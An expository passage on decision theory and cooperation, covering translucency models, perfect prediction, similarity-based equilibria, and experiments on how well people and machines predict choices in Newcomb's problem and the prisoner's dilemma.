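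cooperating = βb − c

defecting = (1 − α)βb,

so she should cooperate when αβb > c. The longer version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2014), gives the proof and has ≥ instead of >. The difference matters only when the two options are worth the same.

This is the condition from the previous section, with αβ as the gap between the other player's chances of cooperating in the two cases. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the benefit must be more than 2.5 times the cost.

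The argument requires only that a player believes others would notice her defecting. In most laboratory games, anonymous players choose on computers and can't see one another. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring the belief with them from everyday life, where they do reveal their plans through their faces and careless remarks, and accept that it is arguably inappropriate in the laboratory. The belief could also last a long time without being true, because someone who always cooperates never finds out whether others would have noticed her defecting.

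### Payoffs and group size

The model predicts that larger groups will cooperate more in some games and less in others. In the public goods game, each player has a dollar to keep or contribute, and every dollar contributed pays ρ to each player, where ρ is less than 1. Contributing costs you 1 − ρ. If you keep your dollar, each of the other N − 1 players may notice and keep theirs, which costs you αβρ per player on average. You should therefore contribute when

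αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ.

If α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, that takes at least 17 players. You lose more by keeping the dollar when more people might notice.

Price competition works the other way. Several firms each set a price between a floor and a ceiling, and the cheapest firm makes all the sales, or shares them if there is a tie. Charging the ceiling price earns you money only if every other firm does too. Suppose there are five firms, the ceiling is twice the floor, and you think each of the others will charge the ceiling price with probability 0.8. The chance that all four do so is 0.41, and that chance of a fifth of the market at the ceiling price is worth less than a guaranteed fifth at the floor price. Cutting your price to the floor is therefore better, however likely the others are to notice.

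Both patterns match the experiments that Capraro and Halpern cite, as do several predictions about payoffs. People cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller, and more in the public goods game when ρ is higher. They cut prices more when the floor is higher. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage, and whoever claims less receives a bonus at the other's expense. Fewer people make the highest claim when the bonus is larger.

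This is only moderate support for the model. Capraro and Halpern knew these results beforehand, and the model predicts only the direction of each change. Even that prediction depends on their assumption that the population includes people with every combination of α and β, and they had no measurements of α. They also acknowledge that a rival model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever does worst, predicts all the same patterns.

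Some other models explain cooperation less well. One assumes that people make random mistakes but choose the better-paying option more often than not, which implies that at most half will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But nearly 80 percent cooperated in one experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost. Translucency could explain this result, since players' beliefs would only have to put αβ above 0.1.

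Capraro and Halpern also apply their model to a result by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 63 percent of people defected when they didn't know the other player's choice, but 90 percent defected when they knew it. A player who has already chosen can't react if you switch to defecting, so translucency gives you no reason to cooperate with her. Evidential decision theory predicts the same difference, because your act is no longer evidence about a choice you already know. The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind of reasoning people used.

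Two of the model's predictions were new, and Capraro and Halpern knew of no experiment that had tested either. The first is that people make the highest claim in the traveller's dilemma more often when the gap between the highest and lowest permitted claims is larger. The second is that only the ratio of the price floor to the price ceiling matters in price competition.

### When each player's move depends on the other's

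The models so far assume that you have some view of how others would react. If both players decide by predicting each other, it is less clear where that view could come from. Suppose two conditional cooperators predict each other perfectly. Whether both cooperate or both defect, their predictions are right and they have followed their rule. You could therefore know that the other player is a perfect predictor who follows her rule and still not know what she will do.

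Other pairs of rules have no consistent outcome. If one player does whatever the other does, and the other does the opposite of the first, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. The game theorist Nigel Howard, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, tried to avoid such problems by arranging rules in levels. At the bottom level, both players cooperate or defect. At the next, one player may choose a rule for responding to the other's move, and at the level above that, the other may choose a rule for responding to those rules. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, one player imitates the other, who cooperates only with an imitator. But Howard's scheme doesn't specify which player should take which role or how many levels to use.

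Danielson wrote players as computer programs that can read and run each other. If each of two programs is written to predict the other's move and do the opposite, they may run forever. Some of Danielson's programs do reach a decision and cooperate with copies of themselves, but they still run forever against some opponents.

Halpern and Pass considered treating each leak of a player's intentions as a move in the game, but a player who reacts to a leak may leak that reaction too, and this can continue without limit. They instead give each player a belief about what the outcome would be once all the reactions were over. This avoids the regress but does not specify what that belief should be.

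### Perfect prediction

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, ends the regress by assuming that the players are rational and know each other's choices, and that this would still have been true if they had chosen differently. One example is a prisoner's dilemma that pays a player 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

1. Defecting pays at least 1. A player who knew that she would be the only one to cooperate would therefore defect, so the two outcomes with a single cooperator are impossible.
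2. Cooperating can now lead only to mutual cooperation, which pays 2. A player who knew that both would defect would get 1, so she would do better to cooperate. Mutual defection is therefore impossible too.
3. Only mutual cooperation is left. Neither player has a reason to defect, because the other would have known and defected as well.

Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer with what he called superrationality, the idea that perfectly rational players in identical positions must make the same choice. Fourny's argument doesn't require identical positions. He proves that, when no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome survives the elimination. If one does survive, any other outcome that is better for one player is worse for another.

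Fourny's procedure sometimes rules out every outcome. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each would rather meet in her own neighbourhood. She values meeting there at 3, meeting in her friend's neighbourhood at 2, waiting alone in her own at 1, and waiting alone in her friend's at 0. The procedure first rules out the outcomes in which they miss each other. Each friend can then get 3 by staying in her own neighbourhood, because the other would have known and come to her. Meeting in either place gives one friend only 2, which she won't accept, so the procedure rules out both meetings as well. Fourny tried 12 million games with three options per player, and about 9 million had a solution.

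In this model, your credence that you will be predicted is 1 both for the act you choose and for the act you reject. Fourny points out that the players only need to believe this, even if it is false. They do need to be certain, because if forecasts were wrong even one time in a hundred, someone might cooperate alone by mistake, and the first step of the argument would fail. An evidential decision theorist facing a conditional cooperator with these payoffs would need an r of only 0.75.

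Fourny doesn't regard his theory as evidential, because he thinks that if you had chosen differently, the forecast would have been different. He argues that this can be true even though your choice doesn't cause the forecast. Causal decision theorists deny this, so his argument won't persuade them to cooperate.

### Measuring how similar the players are

Another way to end the regress is to give both players a measure of how different they are instead of asking them to predict each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study a game in which two principals each choose a policy to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures, with some random error, how different the two policies are. A policy can then cooperate with similar policies and defect against the rest.

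In the main example, a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. Each principal chooses a threshold, and that principal's policy cooperates if the reported difference between the two thresholds is no higher than its own threshold. The reported difference is the actual difference plus an error that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the actual difference is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

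If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose you lower yours by a small amount d. The actual difference is now d, so your policy cooperates only when the error is at most 1 − 2d. It defects with probability 2d, which gains you 2d on average. But the other policy now defects with probability d, which costs you 3d. You are worse off by d, and the other principal would be too if she lowered hers, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

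Causal decision theory can recommend this, because a principal's choice of threshold causes the reported difference. The principals also don't need to guess how predictable they are, because they can calculate how often the other policy will cooperate, as long as they know how the measurement works and how large its errors are.

The principals still have to coordinate, because any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium in this example, and so is mutual defection. At a shared threshold of 0.3, each policy cooperates only 30 percent of the time, yet neither principal can gain by changing only her own policy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitably chosen measure, any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what the other can't stop her from getting. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, but if the measure meets some natural conditions, such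 as assigning the smallest differences to identical policies, the best equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

Reaching a cooperative equilibrium can be hard even when one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation had a payoff of −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs without initial training, the networks generally ended up defecting. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents. Partial cooperation persisted in 26 of these 28 runs, and the average payoff was about −2.77.

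*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines similarity more directly, as the probability s that the other player will change her strategy in the same way if you change yours. If both players are cooperating and you switch to defecting, you save c but lose b with probability s, so cooperation is stable when s is above c/b. In their version of the game, s has to be above 1/2.

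A similarity of 0.5 is a stronger condition than a 50 percent chance that your choices match. If both players start out cooperating, the other player is certain to match you if you cooperate and has a 50 percent chance of matching you if you defect, so the average of r₁ and r₂ is 0.75. In a two-player game, s plays the same role as Capraro and Halpern's α when β is 1. But s need not involve anyone noticing anything, and a causal decision theorist who thinks s reflects only a correlation will still defect.

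Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score and asked them to cooperate or defect. Six of them always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated once the score passed some point between 60 and 80 percent. One model defected at every score. The results show that many models treat such a score as a reason to cooperate, but they don't show that the models check whether it is a good reason. In some trials, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence about how anyone will play. Only two of the five models in those trials recognised this, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

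## Experiments: what people believe about their own predictability, and how predictable they are

A break-even value is only useful if you can compare it with how predictable you are. Psychologists have studied how predictable people believe they are, and how often strangers and computer programs guess people's choices correctly.

### Newcomb's problem for a few dollars

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, most of whom played a small version of Newcomb's problem for real money. Box A always held $1. Players were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. They were also told that the prediction was final, but not how accurate the system was. No AI actually made any predictions, and in the first study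 the program put $3 in Box B every time.

Other players heard that a random device had filled Box B. Their choice gave no evidence about what was inside, so taking only Box B just cost them $1.

| Share who took only Box B | Random device | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 26% | 41% |
| Second study (601 people), no contact with the system | 15.3% | 45% |
| Second study, after some contact with the system | 15.3% | 42% |

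In the last row, "contact" with the AI meant eight exchanges with a chatbot designed to make people feel understood and predicted. It asked about an expensive recent purchase and about luck and regret, then told each person that it knew what they would do next. These exchanges had no detectable effect on people's choices.

Naito and Shirado say that over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their behaviour. That seems too high, because 15 to 26 percent gave up the dollar even when a random device filled the box. The AI raised one-boxing by 15 points in the first study and by 27 to 30 points in the second. These increases are a better estimate of how many people it influenced.

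They also calculate that one-boxing reduced people's earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 percent. If the AI always predicts one-boxing, two-boxers get $4 and one-boxers get $3. If it always predicts two-boxing, two-boxers get $1 and one-boxers get nothing. Since about 43 percent of people one-boxed, one-boxing lowered average earnings by about 43 cents, from either $4 or $1. This calculation assumes that the AI makes the same prediction for everyone. With a real predictor that was right 80 percent of the time about each choice, one-boxers would average $2.40 and two-boxers $1.60.

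### Did the one-boxers reason evidentially?

After choosing, but before seeing what they had won, people in the second study imagined playing the game 100 times. They estimated how often the system would predict the choice they had just made. The average estimate was about 62 for the AI, with or without the chat, and about 50 for the random device.

The break-even accuracy with these payoffs is 2/3. At the average belief of 0.62, taking one box is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14, so an evidential decision theorist with that belief would take both.

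Individual estimates presumably varied around the average, with some people putting the AI's accuracy above 2/3. If those were the people who one-boxed, one-boxers should have given higher estimates than two-boxers. Naito and Shirado found no significant difference, although it was fairly close to significant in the group that had no contact with the AI (p = 0.08).

Naito and Shirado explain this by proposing that people also differ in "internal coherence", or how far they expect to do what they anticipate doing. Someone with high coherence treats her choice as a sign of what the AI foresaw, while someone with low coherence may think the AI foresaw her plan but still treats her final choice as separate from it. Naito and Shirado compared four models of the choices, in which people usually but not always pick the option that looks better. On their main measure of fit, where lower is better,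 random choice scored 830, causal reasoning 729, evidential reasoning 716, and a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning 713.

So beliefs about accuracy help explain the choices, but the mixture is only slightly better than evidential reasoning alone. The estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device, and the probability that the weight was higher with the AI was 83 percent. The figure for the random device means little, because people who faced it thought it would match their choice about half the time, and at 0.5 both kinds of reasoning favor two-boxing by exactly $1. Their choices therefore can't show which kind they used, and the estimate stayed close to the researchers' starting assumption of 0.5.

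Another limitation is that the survey asked each person only how often the AI would predict the choice they had made, so one-boxers reported r₁ and two-boxers reported r₂. An evidential decision theorist needs both, because with these payoffs she should take one box if r₁ and r₂ add up to more than 4/3. A one-boxer who put r₁ at 0.62 would be justified if she thought the AI was right about more than 71 percent of two-boxers, but the survey didn't ask her for that estimate. The results therefore don't refute the evidential explanation, but they give it less support than the rise in one-boxing suggests.

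Participants gave different reasons for one-boxing in their comments. One wrote that if the AI was highly accurate, the only way to maximise the return was to commit to Box B, which is the evidential argument. Others said they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of both boxes, so they did the opposite. This was a mistake, even though they had passed a comprehension check, because Box B was empty if the AI had predicted two-boxing, and taking it alone paid nothing. One-boxers tended to be more willing to take risks and to know more about AI than two-boxers, but their views on free will were no different.

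### Five rounds, and three stories

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. An evidential decision theorist who worked this out would take both boxes in either group, because a prediction that never changes can't depend on her choice.

When Box B was always empty, the share of people taking only that box fell to 30.6 percent by the last round. When it always held $3, the share hardly changed, although people who took only Box B could have earned another dollar each time by taking both boxes.

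Naito and Shirado compare the 30.6 percent with the 15.3 percent who one-boxed with a random device, and conclude that the AI's influence persists after repeated failure. But anyone who had one-boxed throughout had seen four wrong predictions by then and won nothing, while the people with the random device had played only once. Someone who has lost four times might try again with any device, hoping her luck will change. The experiment didn't test this explanation, because no group played five rounds with a random device.

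Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, though the AI hadn't improved. People who kept finding Box B empty had stopped choosing it alone, so a constant prediction of two-boxing was correct more often. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent, but belief rose by about one point per round among people for whom the AI predicted two-boxing and fell by slightly more among the others.

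The third study used stories instead of money. In one, you have interviewed at a company that makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. It has already made its decision, and another company now invites you to interview. Across the three stories, people gave up the extra option 26.7 percent of the time when an AI made the prediction, 36.6 percent when a human expert did, and 10.6 percent when nobody did, so the effect is not limited to AI.

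These stories are less useful as evidence about r. In another, a phone company offers a cheap plan to customers it predicts will use little data, and you decide whether to claim a coupon for free data. You already know how much data you use, so by the tickle defence claiming the coupon tells you little more about the prediction. People also had other motives, such as one participant who wouldn't want to work for a company that hired people in this way.

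### A program that was supposedly right about most people

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had earlier told people how accurate the predictor was. Their 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. They were also told that 92 percent of the people who took only Box B had found the 250 points there, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

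This makes r₁ 0.92 and r₂ 0.83. Taking one box is then worth 230 points on average and taking both 62.5, so the evidential case for one box is very strong. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took one box.

Shafir and Tversky think that people who are uncertain often fail to consider each possibility separately. They use this, rather than evidential reasoning, to explain both one-boxing and the extra cooperation in their prisoner's dilemmas when people didn't know the other player's choice. A one-boxer may not have asked what she would do if the points were there, and then what she would do if they weren't. Her choice alone can't show whether she skipped this step or considered it irrelevant, as an evidential decision theorist would.

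The program did not exist, and Neal lists several reasons why the experiment was not a proper Newcomb problem. The stakes were only about a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than the money, and may not have thought it worth questioning the program's record. They had little time to think, because the whole session took about 40 minutes. It is also unclear whether they believed the stated accuracy applied to them in particular after they had made their choice. The difference between 92 and 83 percent bothers him less, because both figures are high.

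Ahmed makes a different objection. He suspects that participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. If so, the tickle defence would apply, and both decision theories would recommend taking both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow, but sees little reason to think that participants had that belief.

Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that could have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. It would have correctly classified 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because the rule was chosen using the same 40 people it was tested on. There were only 14 two-boxers, so one more mistake among them would have lowered the second figure by seven points. Still, the result is rare evidence of how well a real method, rather than a hypothetical one, could predict this choice, and it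 suggests that people's earlier answers contain some information about it.

### Small changes in wording

If one-boxing depended mainly on r, almost everyone should one-box against a nearly perfect predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* tested this with two versions of a story about a game show. In the second version, a machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. You can take $1,000 or refuse it, and the machine has already sent $1 million to your bank account if it predicted that you would refuse.

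In the first experiment, 84.8 percent of 99 people refused the thousand, the equivalent of one-boxing. In the second, only 33.7 percent of 92 people did. The second experiment differed in three ways. To discourage the idea that people's choices could affect the past, the story now explained that the machine collected information about them before they came on the show. The researchers also recruited people through a different website. And before choosing, people had to work out what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas the first group had answered questions only about correct predictions.

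According to the paper, the questions probably mattered most. Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked, yet most of their participants took one box. Asking only about correct predictions may have led people to ignore the other two outcomes, which two-boxers use to argue that the money is either there or not. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments changed everything at once, so they can't separate the causes. Both experiments also excluded about 70 percent of the people recruited, mostly for failing to follow instructions or answer the questions correctly.

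The researchers then asked people to imagine waking the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal decision theorist who takes the thousand should hope to learn that she refused it, since she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. Of the 61 people who took the thousand in the second experiment, 56 preferred to learn that they had taken it. Perhaps they didn't regard their choice as evidence about the million, despite the machine's record. They may also have just wanted to stand by their answer.

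Both groups faced an excellent predictor, but a large majority of one acted as if r mattered and a large majority of the other did not. In Naito and Shirado's second study, people who thought the AI was right about 62 percent of the time one-boxed more often than people facing a machine that had never been wrong. The share of people who one-box is therefore a poor measure of how predictable they think they are.

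### Do people think they are predictable?

Pronin and Kugler (2010) found in *People believe they have more free will than others* that people consider their own lives less predictable than their peers'. According to Inside Science, fifty college students in the first of their four experiments rated how predictable past and future decisions were on a scale from one to seven. Some rated their own decisions and others rated a roommate's. In two further experiments, people saw more possible paths in their own futures than in other people's, whether the paths were good or bad.

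The first experiment found a very large difference, about 1.1 standard deviations. Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated the experiment three times with a total of 1,031 people and found a combined difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The questions were about decisions such as choosing a university, a career or a spouse. In the largest replication, people who rated only themselves gave an average rating of 3.27, and people who rated only someone else gave 3.58.

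The difference disappeared when the same people rated both themselves and the other person, with an average of 3.44 for each. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that people who can compare the two ratings notice the inconsistency and correct it. If people simply wanted to think well of themselves, the difference should have remained.

A rating of three out of seven isn't a probability, and choosing a spouse has little in common with choosing a box. It is also unclear which rating is more accurate, because people may underestimate how predictable they are or overestimate how well they know their friends. But the result suggests a useful check on r. If a predictor has been right about 77 percent of people, and you set your own r at 0.6 because you feel harder to predict, it helps to ask what value you would give a friend in the same position. Private knowledge can justify the difference,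 as in Neal's model, but your friend has private knowledge too.

In 1998, Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec described an opposite tendency, which they named the illusion of transparency. People overestimate how well others can read their feelings and intentions. In one of their experiments, people told lies or truths to a small group. Liars expected about half of the group to catch them, but only about a quarter did.

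The two findings are compatible. You may think that nobody could have forecast your career when you were 15, and also that everyone in the room can see you are nervous. Which finding matters depends on the predictor. You may be inclined to set r too low against a machine that has studied your history, and too high against someone sitting opposite you in a prisoner's dilemma, where you may be inclined to cooperate because you overestimate your own translucency.

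### How well strangers predict cooperation

Robert Frank, Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this kind of reading in 1993. Groups of three students who didn't know one another talked for half an hour, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Each student then played against the other two and predicted what they would do. The 99 students made 198 predictions, which were right more often than chance would explain.

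In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) tried to repeat this. Their first study, with 60 people, found no ability to predict. They ran two more, then combined all three with the original experiment and two replications by other researchers, giving 1,368 predictions. Overall, people did better than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to hide it.

Players who know what game is coming can discuss it, so they may learn more from promises than from faces. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, prevented this by having 105 students, again in groups of three, talk for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then had $3 to keep or pass on to another member of the group, who would receive double. The students' guesses about one another's choices were no better than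 chance.

Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to other people. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance at predicting the choices. Those who didn't know came closer to beating chance, but were reliably accurate only about people of the opposite sex. Observers judging the same choice didn't agree with each other. Crossing one's arms, leaning back, and touching one's hands or face had predicted selfish choices in an earlier experiment, but didn't in this one.

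The evidence on unannounced games is mixed, since Manson and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found some accuracy. Even very brief impressions may contain some information. For *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed students just before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then asked people around the world to guess the students' choices from photographs or short videos.

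Beating chance is a much lower standard than reaching break-even. In Manson and colleagues' experiment, 66 percent of choices were cooperative, so someone with no skill could have been right about 66 percent of the time by always guessing "cooperate". A guesser has some skill only if r₁ and r₂ add up to more than 1. In the games that Frank and Manson used, a player gives up one unit to give the other player two, so an evidential decision theorist should cooperate with a conditional cooperator only if r₁ and r₂ add up to more than 1.5. A stranger who correctly guessed 80 percent of cooperators and 40 percent of defectors would have some skill, but the total would be 1.2, which is below break-even.

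It also matters whether the other player acts on the guess. Manson and colleagues note that most people in such games are conditional cooperators, rather than people who always cooperate or always defect, which helps the case for cooperating. But the players in their experiment guessed only after choosing, so a defector may say she expected others to defect just to excuse her choice and feel less like a cheat.

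### Machines that guess

Machines have been guessing people's choices since the early 1950s, when engineers at Bell Labs built some to play matching pennies. In this game, you choose one of two options and the machine wins if it guesses which. David Hagelbarger's machine won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds. Claude Shannon then built a simpler one. It kept track of eight situations, such as winning, repeating your choice and winning again. If you had reacted the same way the last two times you were in a situation, it guessed that you would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

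An accuracy of 0.53 for both choices would be enough for an evidential decision theorist to take one box with the usual payoffs in Newcomb's problem. It is also somewhat impressive, because the players were trying to be unpredictable. A one-boxer wants the predictor to be right about her, so she may be easier to predict than someone playing matching pennies.

Newer models are designed to imitate particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model predicted about 69 percent of their answers to a large social survey correctly. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 percent of their own answers, so the model matched their answers 85 percent as well as they did themselves. This comparison is useful because a predictor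 with information only about your stable opinions can't do much better than your own consistency allows.

Predicting behaviour in new experiments seems harder. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built models of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared each person's responses with their model's across 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses language models to predict individuals' decisions across different tasks, including slot-machine games and choices between a sooner and a later reward. A Newcomb predictor would need to predict from other tasks in this way, since hardly anyone has a record of earlier choices between the boxes.

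### How much of a choice is random?

If part of a choice is random, even a better model can't predict that part. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for this limit in the choices of 1,392 people who played a total of 169,376 short games. In each game, players chose between two slot machines with different average payouts. They first made four required choices, which gave them some information about both machines, and then made either one or six free choices.

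Someone with only one choice left should take the machine that looks better, but with six left it can be worth trying the other one, because they can use what they learn. People in the longer games more often chose the machine that looked worse, and their choices seemed more erratic. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether these choices were random or followed a pattern too complicated for the usual three-parameter model.

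They trained seven kinds of neural network on the data. When the networks knew which person was playing, they predicted 81.9 percent of choices in the short games and 75.9 percent of first free choices in the long ones. All seven did worse on the long games. The gap appeared in people's first game, and it remained when some networks could use information from earlier games. Within the long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached and people had less reason to explore.

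Luo and colleagues conclude that exploration is substantially random but admit that their data can't prove it. They didn't record where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or how bored they were. A predictor with a camera or a brain scanner might explain some of the apparent randomness. Still, the result suggests that someone with only a record of your past choices would soon reach a limit on how well they could predict you.

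An accuracy of 76 percent doesn't carry over to the games in this literature, although it looks high enough for most of them. Much of that accuracy comes from differences between games. If one machine has been giving 70 points and the other 40, nearly everyone picks the first, and you can predict this without knowing anything about the player. In Newcomb's problem everyone faces the same boxes, so the predictor has to rely on differences between people. Knowing who was playing added less than three percentage points to the networks' accuracy in the long games, and less than one in the short ones.

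### Measured accuracy and break-even

The break-even accuracy varies widely across the games in these experiments. The table assumes that r is the same for both choices and that the other player always acts on the forecast.

| Game | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's usual sums | 0.5005 |
| Shafir and Tversky's boxes (20 and 250 points) | 0.54 |
| Naito and Shirado's boxes ($1 and $3) | 0.667 |
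| Prisoner's dilemma paying 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 0.714 |
| The dilemmas of Frank and Manson | 0.75 |
| Sparks and colleagues' last two studies | 0.84 |

The only accuracy measured here for a choice between Newcomb's boxes is that of Shafir and Tversky's rule, about 0.70. That is well above the threshold for their own game, just above the one for Naito and Shirado's, and below the one for every prisoner's dilemma in the table. If the rule's true accuracy is only 0.6, which is quite possible with a sample of only 40 people, it would be enough only in the top two rows.

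So an ordinary predictor could plausibly give an evidential decision theorist a reason to take one box when the prize is large. The evidence that strangers can give her a reason to cooperate is much weaker. They can sometimes tell cooperators from defectors, but in these dilemmas she has a reason to cooperate only if they can do it very accurately.

### What small stakes and invented predictors leave open

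When one-boxing costs only a dollar, people may do it out of curiosity, for the thrill of a gamble or to see whether they can beat the machine. Large sums appear only in hypothetical scenarios, where participants lose no real money by refusing $1,000. Face-to-face games can also give people reasons to cooperate that have nothing to do with prediction. Sparks and colleagues point out that students who have just spent half an hour together may suspect that their choices will affect how others treat them later, whatever the experimenter promises.

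Deception also makes Naito and Shirado's 62 percent harder to interpret. Participants had no track record for the AI, so the figure reflects their general impression of what AI can do, perhaps mixed with doubts about whether it had predicted anything. Naito and Shirado expect a system with a proven record to have a stronger effect. That seems likely, but people who know the record is real may also think harder about whether it applies to them.

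A predictor with a real record would allow a sharper test. Suppose it predicted 70 percent of one-boxers and 70 percent of two-boxers correctly, and the researchers truthfully told participants this. Some would play with $1 in Box A and up to $2 in Box B, where the break-even accuracy is 75 percent. Others would play with up to $10 in Box B, where it is 55 percent. Evidential decision theorists should take both boxes in the first game and one box in the second, while causal decision theorists should take both boxes in each. The researchers would have to check that the predictor was 70 percent accurate in both games, because changing the prize could change how predictable people are.
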